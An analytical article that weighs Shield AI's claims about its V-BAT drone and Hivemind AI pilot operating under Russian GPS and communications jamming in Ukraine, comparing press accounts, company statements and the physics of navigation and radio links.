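# Shield AI's claim that its V-BAT drone flew autonomously through Russian jamming in Ukraine

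## What Shield AI claimed, and what jamming does to a drone

Shield AI is an American defence company that makes the V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone, and Hivemind, software that it calls an AI pilot. Since September 2024 the company has said that Ukrainian forces used the V-BAT to find Russian targets far behind the front line while jammers blocked both satellite navigation and radio links. In the best-known case, the target was an air-defence missile system, which Ukrainian rocket artillery then hit. The claim drew attention because electronic warfare, the use of radio signals to disrupt an enemy's equipment, had defeated most of the American drones that reached Ukraine. People often conflate the claim's two parts, which are that the drone kept working under jamming and that AI did work a remote crew would normally do.

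Brandon Tseng, a former Navy SEAL, founded Shield AI in 2015 with his brother Ryan and the engineer Andrew Reiter. Its first product was the Nova, a small four-rotor drone that entered buildings ahead of soldiers. Concrete walls block GPS and radio much as a jammer does, a comparison Ryan Tseng made in an interview at CSIS, a Washington think tank (transcript, *Shield AI's Ryan Tseng on Building an Autonomous Future for the DOD*, 2025).

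The V-BAT came from Martin UAV, which Shield AI agreed to buy in July 2021 (Shield AI, 2021). The aircraft takes off standing on its tail, lifted by a single fan inside a ring-shaped duct, then tips over to fly like an aeroplane, so it needs no runway. It is about nine feet tall, can fly for 12 hours and typically costs about $1 million, according to Heather Somerville's Wall Street Journal article *American Drone Startup Notches Rare Victory in Ukraine* (2024).

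Hivemind, Shield AI's AI pilot, builds a model of the surroundings from cameras, radar and other sensors, then plans and flies a route without remote control, according to Jessica Mathews's Fortune article *Shield AI took its drones from the 'Batcave' to the battlefield* (2025). Not every V-BAT flies with Hivemind. According to the product page for *V-BAT Teams*, Shield AI's package for flying several of the drones together, Hivemind comes in a computer module that a crew can install in minutes in one of the aircraft's three payload bays.

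### Two kinds of jamming

A GPS receiver works out its position by timing signals from satellites about 20,000 km away. Radio power falls with the square of distance. A jammer 20 km from the drone is a thousand times closer than the satellite, so each watt it transmits arrives about a million times stronger, leaving aside differences between antennas. The receiver can no longer separate the satellite signal from the noise, and it stops giving a usable position. (In spoofing, a related technique, the attacker transmits counterfeit satellite signals so that the receiver computes a false position.)

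Communications jamming interferes with the datalink, the radio connection between a drone and its operators. The operators send commands over the link, and the drone sends back video and target positions. If jamming blocks the commands, a drone that depends on a remote pilot has no one controlling it. Jamming can also stop the operators from seeing what the drone's camera is recording.

Jamming can target a drone's radio link to its controller or its satellite navigation, and a drone can survive one kind and fail under the other. In testimony printed in the House Armed Services Committee's *Fielding Technology and Innovation* (2026), Mark Valentine of Skydio, another American drone maker, said Russian forces jammed the radio link and, in many cases, satellite navigation as well. He said Skydio's first drones in Ukraine performed badly because of their radios, and the company rewrote the radio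 software so that it hopped between frequencies. That fix restores the datalink but doesn't help a GPS receiver. A drone that navigates well by camera but has no working link can still complete its route and record everything below, but its operators can't see the recording until it lands.

That delay would be serious for the V-BAT's work in Ukraine, because a mobile missile launcher may have driven off by then. Some Ukrainian drones already coped with jamming by doing all their computing on board, according to Defense One's *US-made jam-resistant drones helped Ukrainians cut through Russia EW* (2024), but these suited one-way attacks, in which the drone carries the explosive. The V-BAT had to send target data back to artillery units while still flying, so "communications were jammed" cannot have meant that it had no working link for the whole flight.

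A jammed drone can still send data to its operators, because jamming works on receivers. A jammer close to the drone can drown out incoming commands while the drone's own transmissions still reach a ground station tens of kilometres from the jammer. Links can also work in bursts, or on a few frequencies the enemy has missed. Somerville wrote that GPS and "most radios" would not work in the airspace the V-BAT crossed, and Ryan Tseng told CSIS that the company had designed for "heavily contested communications". Neither description rules out a partial link. Shield AI has not publicly explained which link carried the target's position.

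### Four things that "autonomous" can mean

A drone that works without GPS or a pilot's commands may still leave a good deal to people. At least four functions are at stake, and each can be automatic while the others are not:

- **Keeping the aircraft flying.** An autopilot holds the drone's balance, height and speed using sensors on board. This is old technology. Hivemind does not replace the V-BAT's autopilot but connects to it, as Shield AI's director of engineering, Willy Logan, explained in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Hivemind and V-BAT*.
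- **Navigating.** Something has to establish where the aircraft is and keep it on its route. GPS normally does the first part. A remote pilot can stand in for GPS by recognising landmarks on the video, but only while the datalink works.
- **Finding targets.** A person watching the video can pick out a missile launcher, or recognition software can flag it. If no video comes down, only the software can do this during the flight.
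- **Deciding to strike.** Someone, or some program, settles that this object should be attacked.

Shield AI's claim is strongest and most specific about navigation. In late 2023, Logan described how the drone's software and its operator share the work of finding targets: the operator sets a task such as searching an area, Hivemind plans the route, and the recognition software flags possible targets to the operator, who decides what happens next. He said the company was "trying to get to" a future in which nobody would need to watch the cameras. Somerville wrote in October 2024 that the V-BAT's technology enabled it to identify targets without a remote pilot, but that capability doesn't establish whether software or a Ukrainian operator first noticed the launcher in August. It is clearer that people made the decision to strike. Ryan Tseng agreed with his interviewer at CSIS that the V-BAT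 was "the spotter", and the Ukrainians fired the rockets.

An early failure shows that a drone can keep flying properly when it can't navigate. Ryan Tseng said in the same interview that, before its success in 2024, Shield AI had designed the V-BAT to take off with GPS and switch to another method of navigation at 200 feet, where the company expected Ukraine's own defensive jammers to take effect. The aircraft lost GPS at about two feet. Its autopilot worked throughout the flight, but it flew some 60 km in the wrong direction while team members chased it by car with a laptop. They found it circling and landed it in a field of sunflowers.

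### Finding the way without GPS

Inertial navigation needs no outside signal. Accelerometers measure changes in speed and gyroscopes measure turns, and a computer adds these up from a known starting point to estimate the present position. Small measurement errors add up too, so a constant error *b* in measured acceleration produces a position error of about ½*bt*² after a time *t*. With an error of 0.001 metres per second squared, that is 1.8 metres after one minute and 180 metres after ten. Better instruments slow this growth but do not stop it, and any error in the starting position or heading carries into every later estimate.

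Visual odometry estimates movement from successive camera images. Software picks out features on the ground, such as the corner of a field or a bend in a road, and measures how far they shift between images. For a camera pointing straight down, the distance travelled is roughly the aircraft's height multiplied by the angle of the shift. At 3,000 metres, a shift of 0.01 radians means 30 metres of travel. Hills make the height above ground hard to know exactly, and if the computer overestimates it by 1%, it overestimates every distance by 1% too. The error therefore tends to grow with distance flown, whereas in inertial navigation it grows with time.

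Neither method can detect drift in its own estimate, but matching camera images to a stored map can. The software compares the ground below with satellite pictures or other mapped features, and a good match gives an actual position, which removes the accumulated drift. Somerville wrote that Shield AI's drones use "software and internal maps", and the Shield AI product page lists visual odometry, localization and mapping among the core functions of the Hivemind module. Ryan Tseng told CSIS that matching fails in cloud, at night and over the ocean, and that a camera looking at the ground works in about one of eight main conditions. He named thermal cameras, star cameras, magnetometers and radio signals as other sources that engineers combine into a single estimate.

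A worked example shows why the corrections matter. Brandon Tseng told Defense One that the V-BAT took off about 40 km from the front and flew 100 km past it, which makes 140 km in one direction. Suppose its navigation drifts by 1% of the distance flown. The figure is illustrative, since Shield AI appears to have published none for the V-BAT:

error = 0.01 × 140 km = 1.4 km

An aircraft can fly home with an error of that size if it regains a signal or recognises the landing area. But the error is too large for aiming a guided rocket at a missile launcher, because the rocket goes to the coordinates its crew enters and the launcher is only about nine metres long. To hold the error to 50 metres at the same rate of drift, the drone would need a new position fix at least every 5 km. That is about every two minutes at the V-BAT's top speed, which Janes, a defence publisher, gives as 157 km/h. Any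 error in the camera's aim adds to the drift. If the camera points half a degree off, the calculated position of a target 5 km away shifts by about 44 metres.

If the target's surroundings are visible in the picture, software or a person can also match the picture to a map and read the target's coordinates directly, so the aircraft's own drift hardly matters. Ryan Tseng said that the V-BAT generated "targetable coordinates without GPS". That is harder than staying in the air, and his claim could be true whether software or an analyst on the ground made the final match.

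### What the company said, in order

Brandon Tseng made the claim to Congress on 16 September 2024, at a hearing on Pentagon purchasing where he argued for more spending on AI pilots. His written testimony, *Brandon Tseng's Statement for U.S. House Armed Services Committee* (Tseng, 2024), said that the Ukrainian military had used the V-BAT for a "first of its kind deep penetration targeting mission". It said that GPS and communications "were jammed" and that the mission produced "strategic effects". He went a little further when speaking to the members, according to the House Armed Services Committee transcript. He said the signals were "being actively jammed", called the effects "unprecedented", and said that "the cutting-edge software that we build" made such operations possible. He called the V-BAT AI-piloted but did not name Hivemind in the written text or his opening remarks. He also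 did not give the mission's target, place, date or distance. Most of these details became public through press interviews six weeks later.

Shield AI's *2024* (2024), the founders' year-end letter to staff dated 31 December, has the strongest wording about jamming. The brothers recalled cheers in an operations centre after a strike mission in which "GPS and Comms were denied the whole time". "Denied" means that a link is unusable, which is a stronger claim than "jammed", since a jammed link may still work noisily and slowly. But the drone reported a target in time for rockets to hit it, which would be hard to do without any communications, so the sentence probably means that normal communications were unavailable. In describing a long-endurance reconnaissance and targeting mission under jamming, the letter also changed "first of its kind" to "first successful". The brothers credited the V-BAT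 with "showcasing autonomy" in Ukraine and mentioned Hivemind in a separate item about jets.

In mid-January 2025 Shield AI announced that it was training Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, the military branch that operates drones. In the release, Brandon Tseng said the V-BAT had "targeted strategic Russian surface-to-air missile systems" under jamming (Shield AI, 2025). By every account the drone only located the systems and did not attack them, though "targeted" can mean either. Hivemind appears only once in the release, in the standard company description at the end. Shield AI also reported recent flights over the Black Sea but did not say whether anyone jammed them or how the aircraft navigated. Open water has no features to match to a map, so navigation there would need a different explanation from navigation over land.

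On 1 April 2025, Shield AI (2025) wrote of the V-BAT "operating with impunity" in places without GPS or communications, and cited Ukraine as proof. A week later, the company issued a release that appeared as ASDNews' *Shield AI Unveils V-BAT Block Upgrade Powered by Hivemind* (2025). The headline suggests that Hivemind comes as standard, but the text describes the aircraft as "Hivemind Pilot-ready", meaning that operators could add the software.

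Then, on 17 April, Shield AI (2025) credited Hivemind by name for the work in Ukraine. James Lythgoe, who runs the company's operations there, called the V-BAT, "powered by our Hivemind autonomy stack", the only long-endurance reconnaissance and strike platform to get through both sides' GPS and communications jammers. The company offered no comparison with other drones to support this. Somerville had reported that a few other American and European companies, including AeroVironment and Germany's Quantum Systems, had also had some success against electronic warfare, so Lythgoe's claim depends heavily on its qualifiers. "Powered by" also doesn't specify which of the four functions the software performed on any particular flight.

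### When the V-BAT began to work under jamming

A Shield AI representative said the V-BAT had been operational in Ukraine since August 2024 (Tamara Rozouvan, *Shield AI's V-BAT UAS operational in Ukraine since August 2024*, Janes). Some accounts of the claim give the broader range "2022–2024", but the drone's earlier efforts had failed.

When Shield AI agreed to buy Martin UAV in 2021, it planned to put its Hivemind software on the V-BAT. Pat Host (2021) reported for Janes that in October of that year the company was offering the US Army one version of the aircraft without Hivemind and, for a later stage of the same competition, another with it. Defense Advancement's notice about the Army bid, *New GPS-denied Navigation and Target Designation Features for V-BAT UAS*, linked the drone's ability to work without GPS to the "future porting" of Hivemind.

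Ryan Tseng told CSIS that Shield AI got involved at the outset of Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 and sent some aircraft "pretty early on", suspecting that they might lack the right capabilities. The aircraft failed. Nathan Michael, the company's chief technology officer, attributed this to jamming when he spoke to Mathews in December 2025, saying that the first V-BATs in Ukraine had no Hivemind on board and could not cope with the loss of GPS and communications. Tseng's interviewer, Gregory Allen, put this first attempt in 2022, but no more exact date for the first shipment appears to be public.

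Several reports seem to contradict this. Defense One wrote that the company "originally" brought the drones to Ukraine in June 2024. Ivan Khomenko, in *US Experimental V-BAT Drones Undergoing Secret Testing with Ukrainian Armed Forces*, also reported that the first batch arrived in June, and Kyiv Post recalled rumours of testing from the same month. Most likely, the drones that arrived in June 2024 were the first adapted aircraft, since two senior executives have described the earlier failure and had little to gain by inventing it.

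Shield AI was selling the V-BAT as able to operate under jamming before it had fixed the drone's problems with it. In October 2023 it put teams of Hivemind-flown V-BATs on sale, for operation in jammed airspace from 2024, according to Inside Unmanned Systems. That month Brandon Tseng told Breaking Defense (2023) that the AI pilot could perform under electronic warfare and that the company had been working on the problem for eight years. In May 2024 he told S&P Global that Hivemind let aircraft manoeuvre without GPS, communications or a remote pilot, and that no other company in the world could do this. The V-BAT had not yet passed a Ukrainian jamming test, and if Allen's date is right, V-BATs without the software had already failed in Ukraine.

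Michael said that incorporating Hivemind took roughly eight months. Mathews dates the work to 2024, but counting back eight months from a June test gives a start around October 2023, so the work probably spanned both years. That summer, the drone passed a jamming test on a range and then completed a mission over Russian-held territory. The first attempt at a mission had ended in a sunflower field, and the software was changed within 24 hours, before the successful flight.

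By Shield AI's account, V-BATs without Hivemind failed and later ones with it succeeded. This is the best support in that account for giving Hivemind some of the credit. But Shield AI has not published what else changed between the two versions, and a new radio or antenna could account for part of the improvement, as frequency-hopping did for Skydio's drones.

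## The jamming test and the battlefield mission of summer 2024

Ukrainian testers spent two days trying to bring down a V-BAT with seven jammers at full power on a testing range west of Kyiv. Somerville reported in the Wall Street Journal, citing the testers and a Ukrainian military document, that the drone kept flying. She did not date the test, but it was almost certainly the electronic-warfare trial described by Defense One, for which Shield AI took V-BATs to Ukraine in June 2024. Brandon Tseng told Defense One that the aircraft "flew within 1,000 meters of these jammers" and that they had no effect on it.

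People outside the company vouch for this result. Defense One obtained a June report in which the Ukrainian military said the V-BAT could work under heavy jamming in ways that other drones could not. Khomenko wrote that a report on the trials came from Ukraine's military research institute and contained pictures of the drones in the country, with some details censored. Mathews, writing in Fortune, reviewed Ukrainian documents and reported that, according to them, the test was a success. The three outlets may all have seen the same report. No full copy appears to be public, so outsiders can't check how many flights the testers made, what they counted as a pass, or how far the drone's estimate of its position was from its true position.

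The jamming was probably stronger than a V-BAT would meet on most missions. Armor Harris, who leads the aircraft's development at Shield AI, told the military news site The War Zone that the V-BAT generally flies at around 15,000 feet (4,600 metres). Argentina's defence university, UNDEF, reprinted the interview as *El drone V-Bat prueba sus capacidades en la guerra de Ucrania*. To come within 1,000 metres of a jammer on the ground, the drone had to fly far below its usual altitude. At 1,000 metres, the jamming signal is about 20 times stronger than it would be directly above the same jammer at 4,600 metres.

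A Ukrainian drone pilot with the call sign Kord, who had tested the V-BAT, told Somerville that a lot of drones "don't pass this test". A high failure rate would make the V-BAT's pass more meaningful, but neither Kord nor Tseng gave a figure.

The jammers on the range were Ukrainian, according to the War Zone article. Harris said that the company had also flown against "the best jammers that Russia has", but he didn't say where. No account lists the frequencies that the seven jammers covered, so they may have jammed satellite navigation more heavily than the drone's datalink. Ukranews, a Ukrainian news site, cited Defense One's article for its claim that the V-BATs kept "communication and control" close to the jammers, but that article contains no such statement. Ukranews also wrote that the tests convinced sceptical allies, although Tseng had told Defense One the opposite, so its report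 is weak evidence that the datalink kept working.

Ryan Tseng's story of the flight that ended in a sunflower field shows a gap in the June test. By his account, the V-BAT got lost a day or two before the successful mission, so it had already passed the test. On the range, it may have taken off with GPS and been jammed only once it was in the air. Its autopilot might also have kept it flying with a poor estimate of its position.

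To measure Hivemind's contribution, the testers would have had to fly the same aircraft through the same jamming with the software off. No published account mentions such a comparison. Harris credited a navigation system that does not need GPS and, separately, a communications system that works under heavy jamming. Either could account for the result on the test range. Over a small area, good inertial sensors alone might have kept the drone roughly on course for several minutes at a time.

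### The August mission

The June result did not convince NATO and American sceptics, who insisted on an experiment against Russian forces, according to Defense One. That experiment took place in August near Dnipro, in south-eastern Ukraine, after Russian jamming had disabled the reconnaissance drones used by a group of Ukrainian special operators. Brandon Tseng said that they launched the V-BAT about 40 km from the front and flew it 100 km past the line. There they found Russian Buk air-defence missiles, which NATO calls the SA-11, and called in a strike by HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher.

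Nearly every detail of this account comes from Tseng. Defense One wrote that he witnessed the operation, which makes him a better source than an executive repeating what others told him, but he was also trying to sell the drone. He is the only source for the launch point and the type of munition. Somerville also attributed the sighting and the strike to him. Her figure for the flight, more than 60 miles (about 97 km), agrees with his if she meant the depth behind the front and not the total distance from the launch point.

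The best support from outside the company is in Mathews's article, where she wrote that Ukrainian documents recorded success in both the range test and the August mission. A report written in June can't have covered a mission in August, so at least one more document must exist. But Mathews did not quote it, and a "successful" mission could mean that the drone completed its flight, that it found the target, or that the strike destroyed the target.

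Kord's quoted remarks support the account of the mission less than some coverage suggests. Defense One wrote that a Ukrainian operator who spoke to the Journal had backed up Tseng's account, and Kord is the only operator the Journal quoted. He told Somerville that the V-BAT "feels like a good drone for battle" and that many others lack the capabilities to pass the test. He does not mention a missile system, a strike, or the flight behind Russian lines in those quotations, though he may have told Somerville more than she printed. Kyiv Post summarized her article more carefully, attributing its account of the range test to Ukrainian testers and a military document, but its account of the mission to Shield AI.

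It is also unclear who controlled the drone. Brandon Tseng told Congress that the Ukrainian military had used it for the mission. His brother told CSIS that after the failed first attempt "the team" changed the software, replanned the operation and executed it. If company engineers did much of the work, the mission is weak evidence of how an ordinary Ukrainian crew would have managed.

Video or satellite images could settle whether the strike happened. Ukrainian units often publish drone footage of hits on air-defence vehicles, and a burned launcher can leave marks visible from orbit. The V-BAT might have filmed the strike itself, since Defense One wrote that it can send back damage assessments. But Somerville, Defense One and Mathews cite no such images, and none gives the day of the mission or the target's exact location, so an analyst would struggle to match a published video of a burning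 Buk to this flight.

The Russian site www1.ru (2024) ran the story three days after the American articles appeared, but included no Russian confirmation. It attributed the account to the Wall Street Journal, although its figures, including 11 Buk systems, had appeared in Defense One.

### One missile system, eleven, or a storage site

The accounts disagree about what the drone found.

| Account | Target | Location or distance | Who supplied the account |
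|---|---|---|---|
| Somerville | One surface-to-air missile system | More than 60 miles, deep in Russian-held territory | Brandon Tseng |
| Defense One | SA-11 missiles on "11 Buks" | 100 km past the front | Brandon Tseng |
| Rozouvan | Several Buk-M1 systems | About 100 km behind the front | A Shield AI representative |
| CSIS | One SA-11 | Deep in Russian-held territory | Ryan Tseng |
| Mathews | One surface-to-air missile system | A 60-mile mission | Ukrainian documents, at least for its success |
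| Khomenko | A missile storage site | 100 km behind the lines, in occupied Kherson region | Brandon Tseng, in Defense One |

The number 11 is most likely a slip in speech or transcription. Tseng had just said "SA-11", and an editor at Defense One inserted "on" in brackets to make the rest of the sentence readable. He may have repeated the weapon's name as "SA-11 Buks". The same article dated his testimony to Congress to August, but the House Armed Services Committee heard him on 16 September.

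Tseng could also have meant that the drone found a whole battalion. Buk launchers work with a radar vehicle, a command post and loaders, and a full Buk-M1 battalion has eleven vehicles under the standard Soviet organisation. But that would be a far larger success than finding one missile system, and it would be odd for the company never to have repeated the claim.

The difference between one system and several matters less. "System" can mean a single launcher or a group of vehicles that fight together, and Ryan Tseng's rough value of $100 million suits a group better. The representative who spoke to Rozouvan described a series of operations in August, so the plural may also cover more than one flight. Later retellings don't settle the question. Army Recognition, a defence news site, reports a single Buk-M1, for example, but it relied on the same Defense One interview that the number 11 came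 from.

Khomenko's mention of a storage site looks like an error. He credited the episode to Tseng's interview with Defense One, in which Tseng spoke of surface-to-air missiles and did not mention a store or Kherson region. Somebody may have read "missiles" as a stockpile while translating or summarising. The location is possible, because part of occupied Kherson region lies about 100 km behind where the front ran south of Dnipro that summer, but it is unclear where Khomenko got it.

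### What the strike implies about navigation

Tseng's distances make it unclear which weapon was used. The guided rockets that HIMARS usually fires reach about 80 km, so they could not have hit a target 100 km beyond the front, even from a launcher at the front line. HIMARS can also fire ATACMS, a larger American missile that reaches 165 to 300 km depending on the version, and Ukraine had received some by then. The Spanish introduction to the UNDEF reprint mentions ATACMS, citing company sources. Tseng spoke of "airburst rounds", which might describe the ATACMS versions that open above the target and scatter small bombs. If ATACMS was not used, the Buk may have been closer to the front than the farthest point of the drone's flight.

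An area weapon would have needed less exact coordinates. If it covered a patch 200 metres across, it could still have hit the target with an error of several tens of metres, but not with the 1.4 km error that builds up over 140 km at a drift of 1%. If the strike happened as Tseng described and the V-BAT supplied the coordinates, software or a person must have corrected the drone's position estimate or matched the target's surroundings to a map. This makes the mission better evidence of working navigation than the range test, where the drone may not have had to fly far.

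Those corrections would have mattered more the longer the drone searched. Tseng told Defense One that a V-BAT can stay over its search area for eight to 11 hours. Harris put its loitering speed at around 50 knots (93 km/h), so eight hours of circling would add about 740 km to the distance flown. At the same illustrative rate of drift, a drone that never corrected its position could be more than 7 km off by the end. None of the accounts gives the length of the August flight.

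Jamming could also affect the weapon. At the September hearing, Tseng said that HIMARS munitions that rely mainly on GPS have "highly volatile" effects and rarely hit. A hit in August required both good coordinates and a munition that stayed on course, so the munition could have caused a miss even if the coordinates were good.

### How the target's position got back

The target's coordinates had to reach the HIMARS crew despite the jamming. Somerville wrote that the drone "alerted the Ukrainians", and Defense One reported that it relayed targeting data to artillery units, but neither explained how.

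Harris gave the fullest answer, though he was speaking about the V-BAT in general. He said its communications system could operate in a "highly jammed environment". He also said that onboard software sifts the camera data and sends only the relevant images, with coordinates, to the ground station, so the drone doesn't have to transmit several streams of high-resolution video.

Sending less data helps a great deal under jamming. Claude Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel gives the highest rate at which a radio link can carry data without errors:

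C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

Here *C* is the rate in bits per second, *B* is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and *S/N* is the strength of the signal divided by that of the noise, including the jamming. Suppose the link uses a band of 1 MHz and the jamming is 100 times stronger than the signal. The limit is about 14,000 bits per second. Ordinary video at 2 million bits per second would need about 140 times as much, but a 200-byte message with a target's type and coordinates could get through in about a tenth of a second, and a 50-kilobyte photograph in half a minute. These figures are only illustrative, and real radios fall short of the limit, but a link too slow for flying a drone by video could still carry a target report.

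Distance alone would not have prevented a direct link. A drone at 15,000 feet over flat country has a line of sight of about 280 km to an antenna on the ground, twice the 140 km between the launch point and the farthest point of the flight. A second aircraft could also have relayed the signal. Army Recognition lists communications relays among the equipment a V-BAT can carry, but nobody has reported that the Ukrainians used a relay in August.

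A satellite link is possible but less likely. ASDNews listed satellite communications among the new features of the upgraded V-BAT in April 2025. According to Militarnyi's *Shield AI Upgrades V-BAT Drone with Extended Flight Range*, the feature lets operators control the drone beyond their line of sight. The company presented this equipment as new in 2025, so it was probably not standard in summer 2024, though engineers could have fitted a terminal specially. Reports of a Starlink link date from 2026.

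The drone could also have recorded the target and flown back towards Ukrainian lines until its radio worked. At top speed, the V-BAT takes nearly 40 minutes to fly 100 km. A Russian Buk crew can pack up and drive off in about five minutes, so this would have worked only if the crew had stayed where it was.

In *Betting on Autonomous Aircraft* (2026), an interview with War on the Rocks, Brandon Tseng said that Ukraine had forced the company to design for "zero dependency on connectivity". This is compatible with Harris's account if Tseng meant that the drone can fly and search without a connection, but the phrase can't have applied to the whole operation in August.

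The capacity of the link also helps show whether the operators or the software first noticed the Buk. If the V-BAT could send only occasional pictures and coordinates, the software on board probably chose which pictures to send and therefore did at least the first part of the search. Shield AI could clear this up by saying what the operators saw on their screens when the drone found the target.

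## Service in Ukraine since 2025, and a former employee's allegations

Shield AI has given several totals for the V-BAT's work in Ukraine since the August 2024 mission. They cover different periods and count different things.

| Total | Period | What it counts | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 130 | Up to 17 April 2025, with no start date | Sorties, including training | Shield AI |
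| More than 170 | August 2024 to 9 June 2025 | Sorties, all without GPS | Ryan Tseng, speaking to CSIS |
| More than 35 | 2025, up to December | Missions | The company, quoted by Mathews |
| More than 200 | 2025, up to December | Russian targets identified | The company, quoted by Mathews |

A sortie is one flight by one aircraft, whatever its purpose. In its April release, Shield AI counted operator training flights together with flights that supported operations, and didn't say how many there were of each. The June total counts flights since the August mission, according to Defense Daily's *Shield AI's V-BAT Continues Operations In Support Of Ukrainian Forces, Tseng Says*, so it almost certainly includes the April total. Adding the two would count about 130 flights twice.

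The company's reported sortie total rose by about 40 in less than eight weeks, or roughly five flights a week if it started counting from the same date both times. Its mission total averages fewer than one a week. Either most of the flights were for training and testing, or a typical mission took several flights.

Some missions certainly took more than one flight. Mathews wrote that in April 2025 a V-BAT flew some 80 km into Russian-held territory south of Zaporizhzhia over two days, found two military headquarters and barracks from which Russian crews were flying small attack drones, and then helped to destroy them. A V-BAT can stay up for about 13 hours, so it must have landed at least once in between. This mission is weaker evidence of navigation under jamming than the strike on the Buk, because buildings don't move. The drone's pictures would still have been useful after it landed, and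 an analyst could have read the buildings' coordinates off a satellite map.

The 200 targets average nearly six per mission. A "target" could be anything from a truck to a command post, and the company did not say how many Ukrainian forces hit, how many were misidentified, or whether software or a person identified them. Mathews also credited the company's drones with helping to destroy some $400 million worth of Russian weapons. The Buk from August 2024 would account for a quarter of that by Ryan Tseng's rough valuation.

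Nobody outside the company appears to have checked these totals. Fortune added a note to Mathews's article in March 2026, after Shield AI told the magazine that 2025 financial data it had supplied was inaccurate. The correction concerned revenue, not missions, but the wrong figures had stood for three months until the company withdrew them.

### What 170 flights without GPS would show

Ryan Tseng told CSIS that none of the 170 sorties had GPS "at any point in the mission". This is the company's most useful figure for judging its claim, but it doesn't measure how often the drone met Russian jamming. Ukraine's own jammers block GPS far from the front, as Shield AI's engineers learned when their aircraft lost GPS two feet off the ground. The engineers may also have stopped using GPS after that flight. A training flight over friendly territory could therefore count towards the 170.

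None of the totals includes losses, and a sortie counts whether or not the drone returns. But the size of the fleet limits how many the Ukrainians can have lost. Mathews reported in December 2025 that Shield AI had sent "over 16" V-BATs to Ukraine. If 16 aircraft flew 170 sorties, at most about one flight in ten could have ended in a loss. The fleet was probably smaller in June, which would lower that maximum. If the company's figures are right, V-BATs usually returned without GPS. That is good evidence that their navigation worked, though a crew with a working datalink could have guided some of the flights home, especially in training.

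### Aircraft requested and sent

Ukraine had asked for many more aircraft than it received. DroneXL's *US AI Powered Drones Prove Their Worth in Ukraine* (2024) reported that the government had requested hundreds of Shield AI's systems, which means at least 200. More than a year later, Mathews reported about 16, less than a tenth of that number.

The shortfall could have had causes other than users' disappointment with the drone. At about $1 million each, 200 V-BATs would cost some $200 million, and Mathews put the output of Shield AI's factory near Dallas at 200 a year for all customers. European allies bought most of the aircraft that reached Ukraine, so the number delivered also depended on what they were willing to pay. Ukraine's defence ministry named Shield AI a "verified business partner" only in late August 2025, which allowed it to compete for state contracts.

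Rozouvan (2025), in *Shield AI pairing V-BAT with strike platform made by unnamed Ukrainian company*, reported that Shield AI had donated four V-BATs to a unit of the Unmanned Systems Forces that was testing them alongside a Ukrainian strike drone. It is unclear whether Mathews's figure includes these four.

In its April release, Shield AI credited the 130 sorties to its "Kyiv-based operations team", working alongside Ukrainian forces. Mathews wrote that 30 employees, nearly all of them former Ukrainian soldiers, help to plan missions, monitor flights and fix problems. So the record mostly shows how the V-BAT performs with Shield AI's specialists helping. An army that bought the drone without that support might get worse results.

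Russia may also have noticed the drone. In April 2025, two Shahed attack drones hit a hangar in Kyiv where Shield AI's team had been working two weeks earlier. Lythgoe, who runs the company's Ukrainian operations, had moved the team out because he was worried about the attention the V-BAT was getting. He said he had heard that the Russians were "very aware of a new capability". Mathews saw a photograph and video of the wrecked hangar, which support the account of the strike but can't show why Russia chose the building.

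### What Ukrainian operators have described

In the April 2025 release, Shield AI said the Unmanned Systems Forces had found that the V-BAT's ability to work without GPS or communications gave it "a decisive advantage" over other drones in the region. The company did not name or directly quote any officer, so journalists who interviewed operators are better sources.

In early March 2026, a V-BAT was flying over the Black Sea towards a gas field off Ukraine's southern coast, according to CBS News' *American-made technology guiding Ukraine's strikes into Russia* (2026). Operators watching its video feed saw what appeared to be Russian soldiers and military equipment. The drone therefore had a link good enough to send video in flight, and people at least helped to find the target. Recognition software may have drawn their attention to the soldiers first, but CBS News' account of the flight does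 not mention this.

It is hard to tell how the drone navigated on such a flight. Even over open water, the drone or its crew could have corrected the estimated position using a gas platform, which is fixed and has known coordinates. Or the drone may have had GPS that day.

One operator told CBS that they concentrate on targets that are expensive, strategically important or hard to replace, according to a summary by the Russian outlet Lenta.ru, *Стало известно о применении американских дронов для атак по России* (2026). That would help explain why the company reported so few missions in 2025, since a unit with a handful of million-dollar aircraft has good reason to save them for valuable targets.

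In *Ukraine Using American Drones for Intelligence Collection Inside Russia*, Kyle Anzalone (2026) quoted an operator who praised the V-BAT's range and said that the unit's other systems "can't compete with it in terms of endurance or communications". The operator also valued being able to confirm what was at a site without flying close to it. A drone that watches from a distance can avoid some of the strongest jamming, so part of the V-BAT's success may come from its camera and endurance. The operator did not mention autonomy in the remarks Anzalone quoted.

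### The Starlink report

Anzalone also wrote that the V-BAT communicates with a terminal for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. He gave no source, and the claim needs confirmation from Shield AI or the Ukrainian operators. It is plausible because the company had advertised satellite communications for the upgraded V-BAT a year earlier. The live video from the gas field doesn't prove that the drone used a satellite link, because a drone flying at 15,000 feet well out at sea can reach an antenna on the coast directly.

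A Starlink link would be much harder to jam than GPS. Starlink satellites orbit at about 550 km and GPS satellites about 36 times higher, so a Starlink signal sent at the same power arrives about 1,300 times stronger, ignoring differences between antennas. The terminal also receives mainly through a narrow beam pointed at the sky. A jammer on the ground lies outside that beam, and the drone's body may block part of the jammer's signal. Jamming that cuts off GPS and an ordinary datalink could therefore leave Starlink working.

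If the V-BAT does carry a terminal, "communications-denied" has a narrower meaning for its recent flights than most readers would assume. Russian forces may have jammed every direct radio link while the crew still watched live video, sent commands and steered by landmarks. A long flight behind Russian lines would then be much better evidence of a good connection than of what the software could do alone.

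Ukraine already flies other drones over satellite internet. *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea's highways* (Farrell, 2026) describes the Zozulia, a one-way attack drone with a simple petrol engine and a wooden propeller. Its crews can operate it over satellite internet from a control room anywhere in Ukraine. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, said his forces could destroy even the most heavily defended targets in Crimea wherever Starlink reached, according to PBS's *Ukraine's drone chief says push to cripple Russia in Crimea*.

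A satellite link can fail as well. On 19 October 2026, throttling of Ukraine's Starlink connection hampered the country's air defences during a Russian strike that killed five people in a park, according to CBS News' *Photos show Ukraine's Starlink was throttled during Russian strike* (2026). A drone that can navigate by itself could continue its mission or fly home during such an interruption, so software like Hivemind would still be useful on an aircraft with Starlink.

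The V-BATs of summer 2024 probably had no satellite terminal. If so, the August mission remains better evidence of onboard navigation than the later gas-field flight, although that flight has better witnesses.

### The US Army exercise

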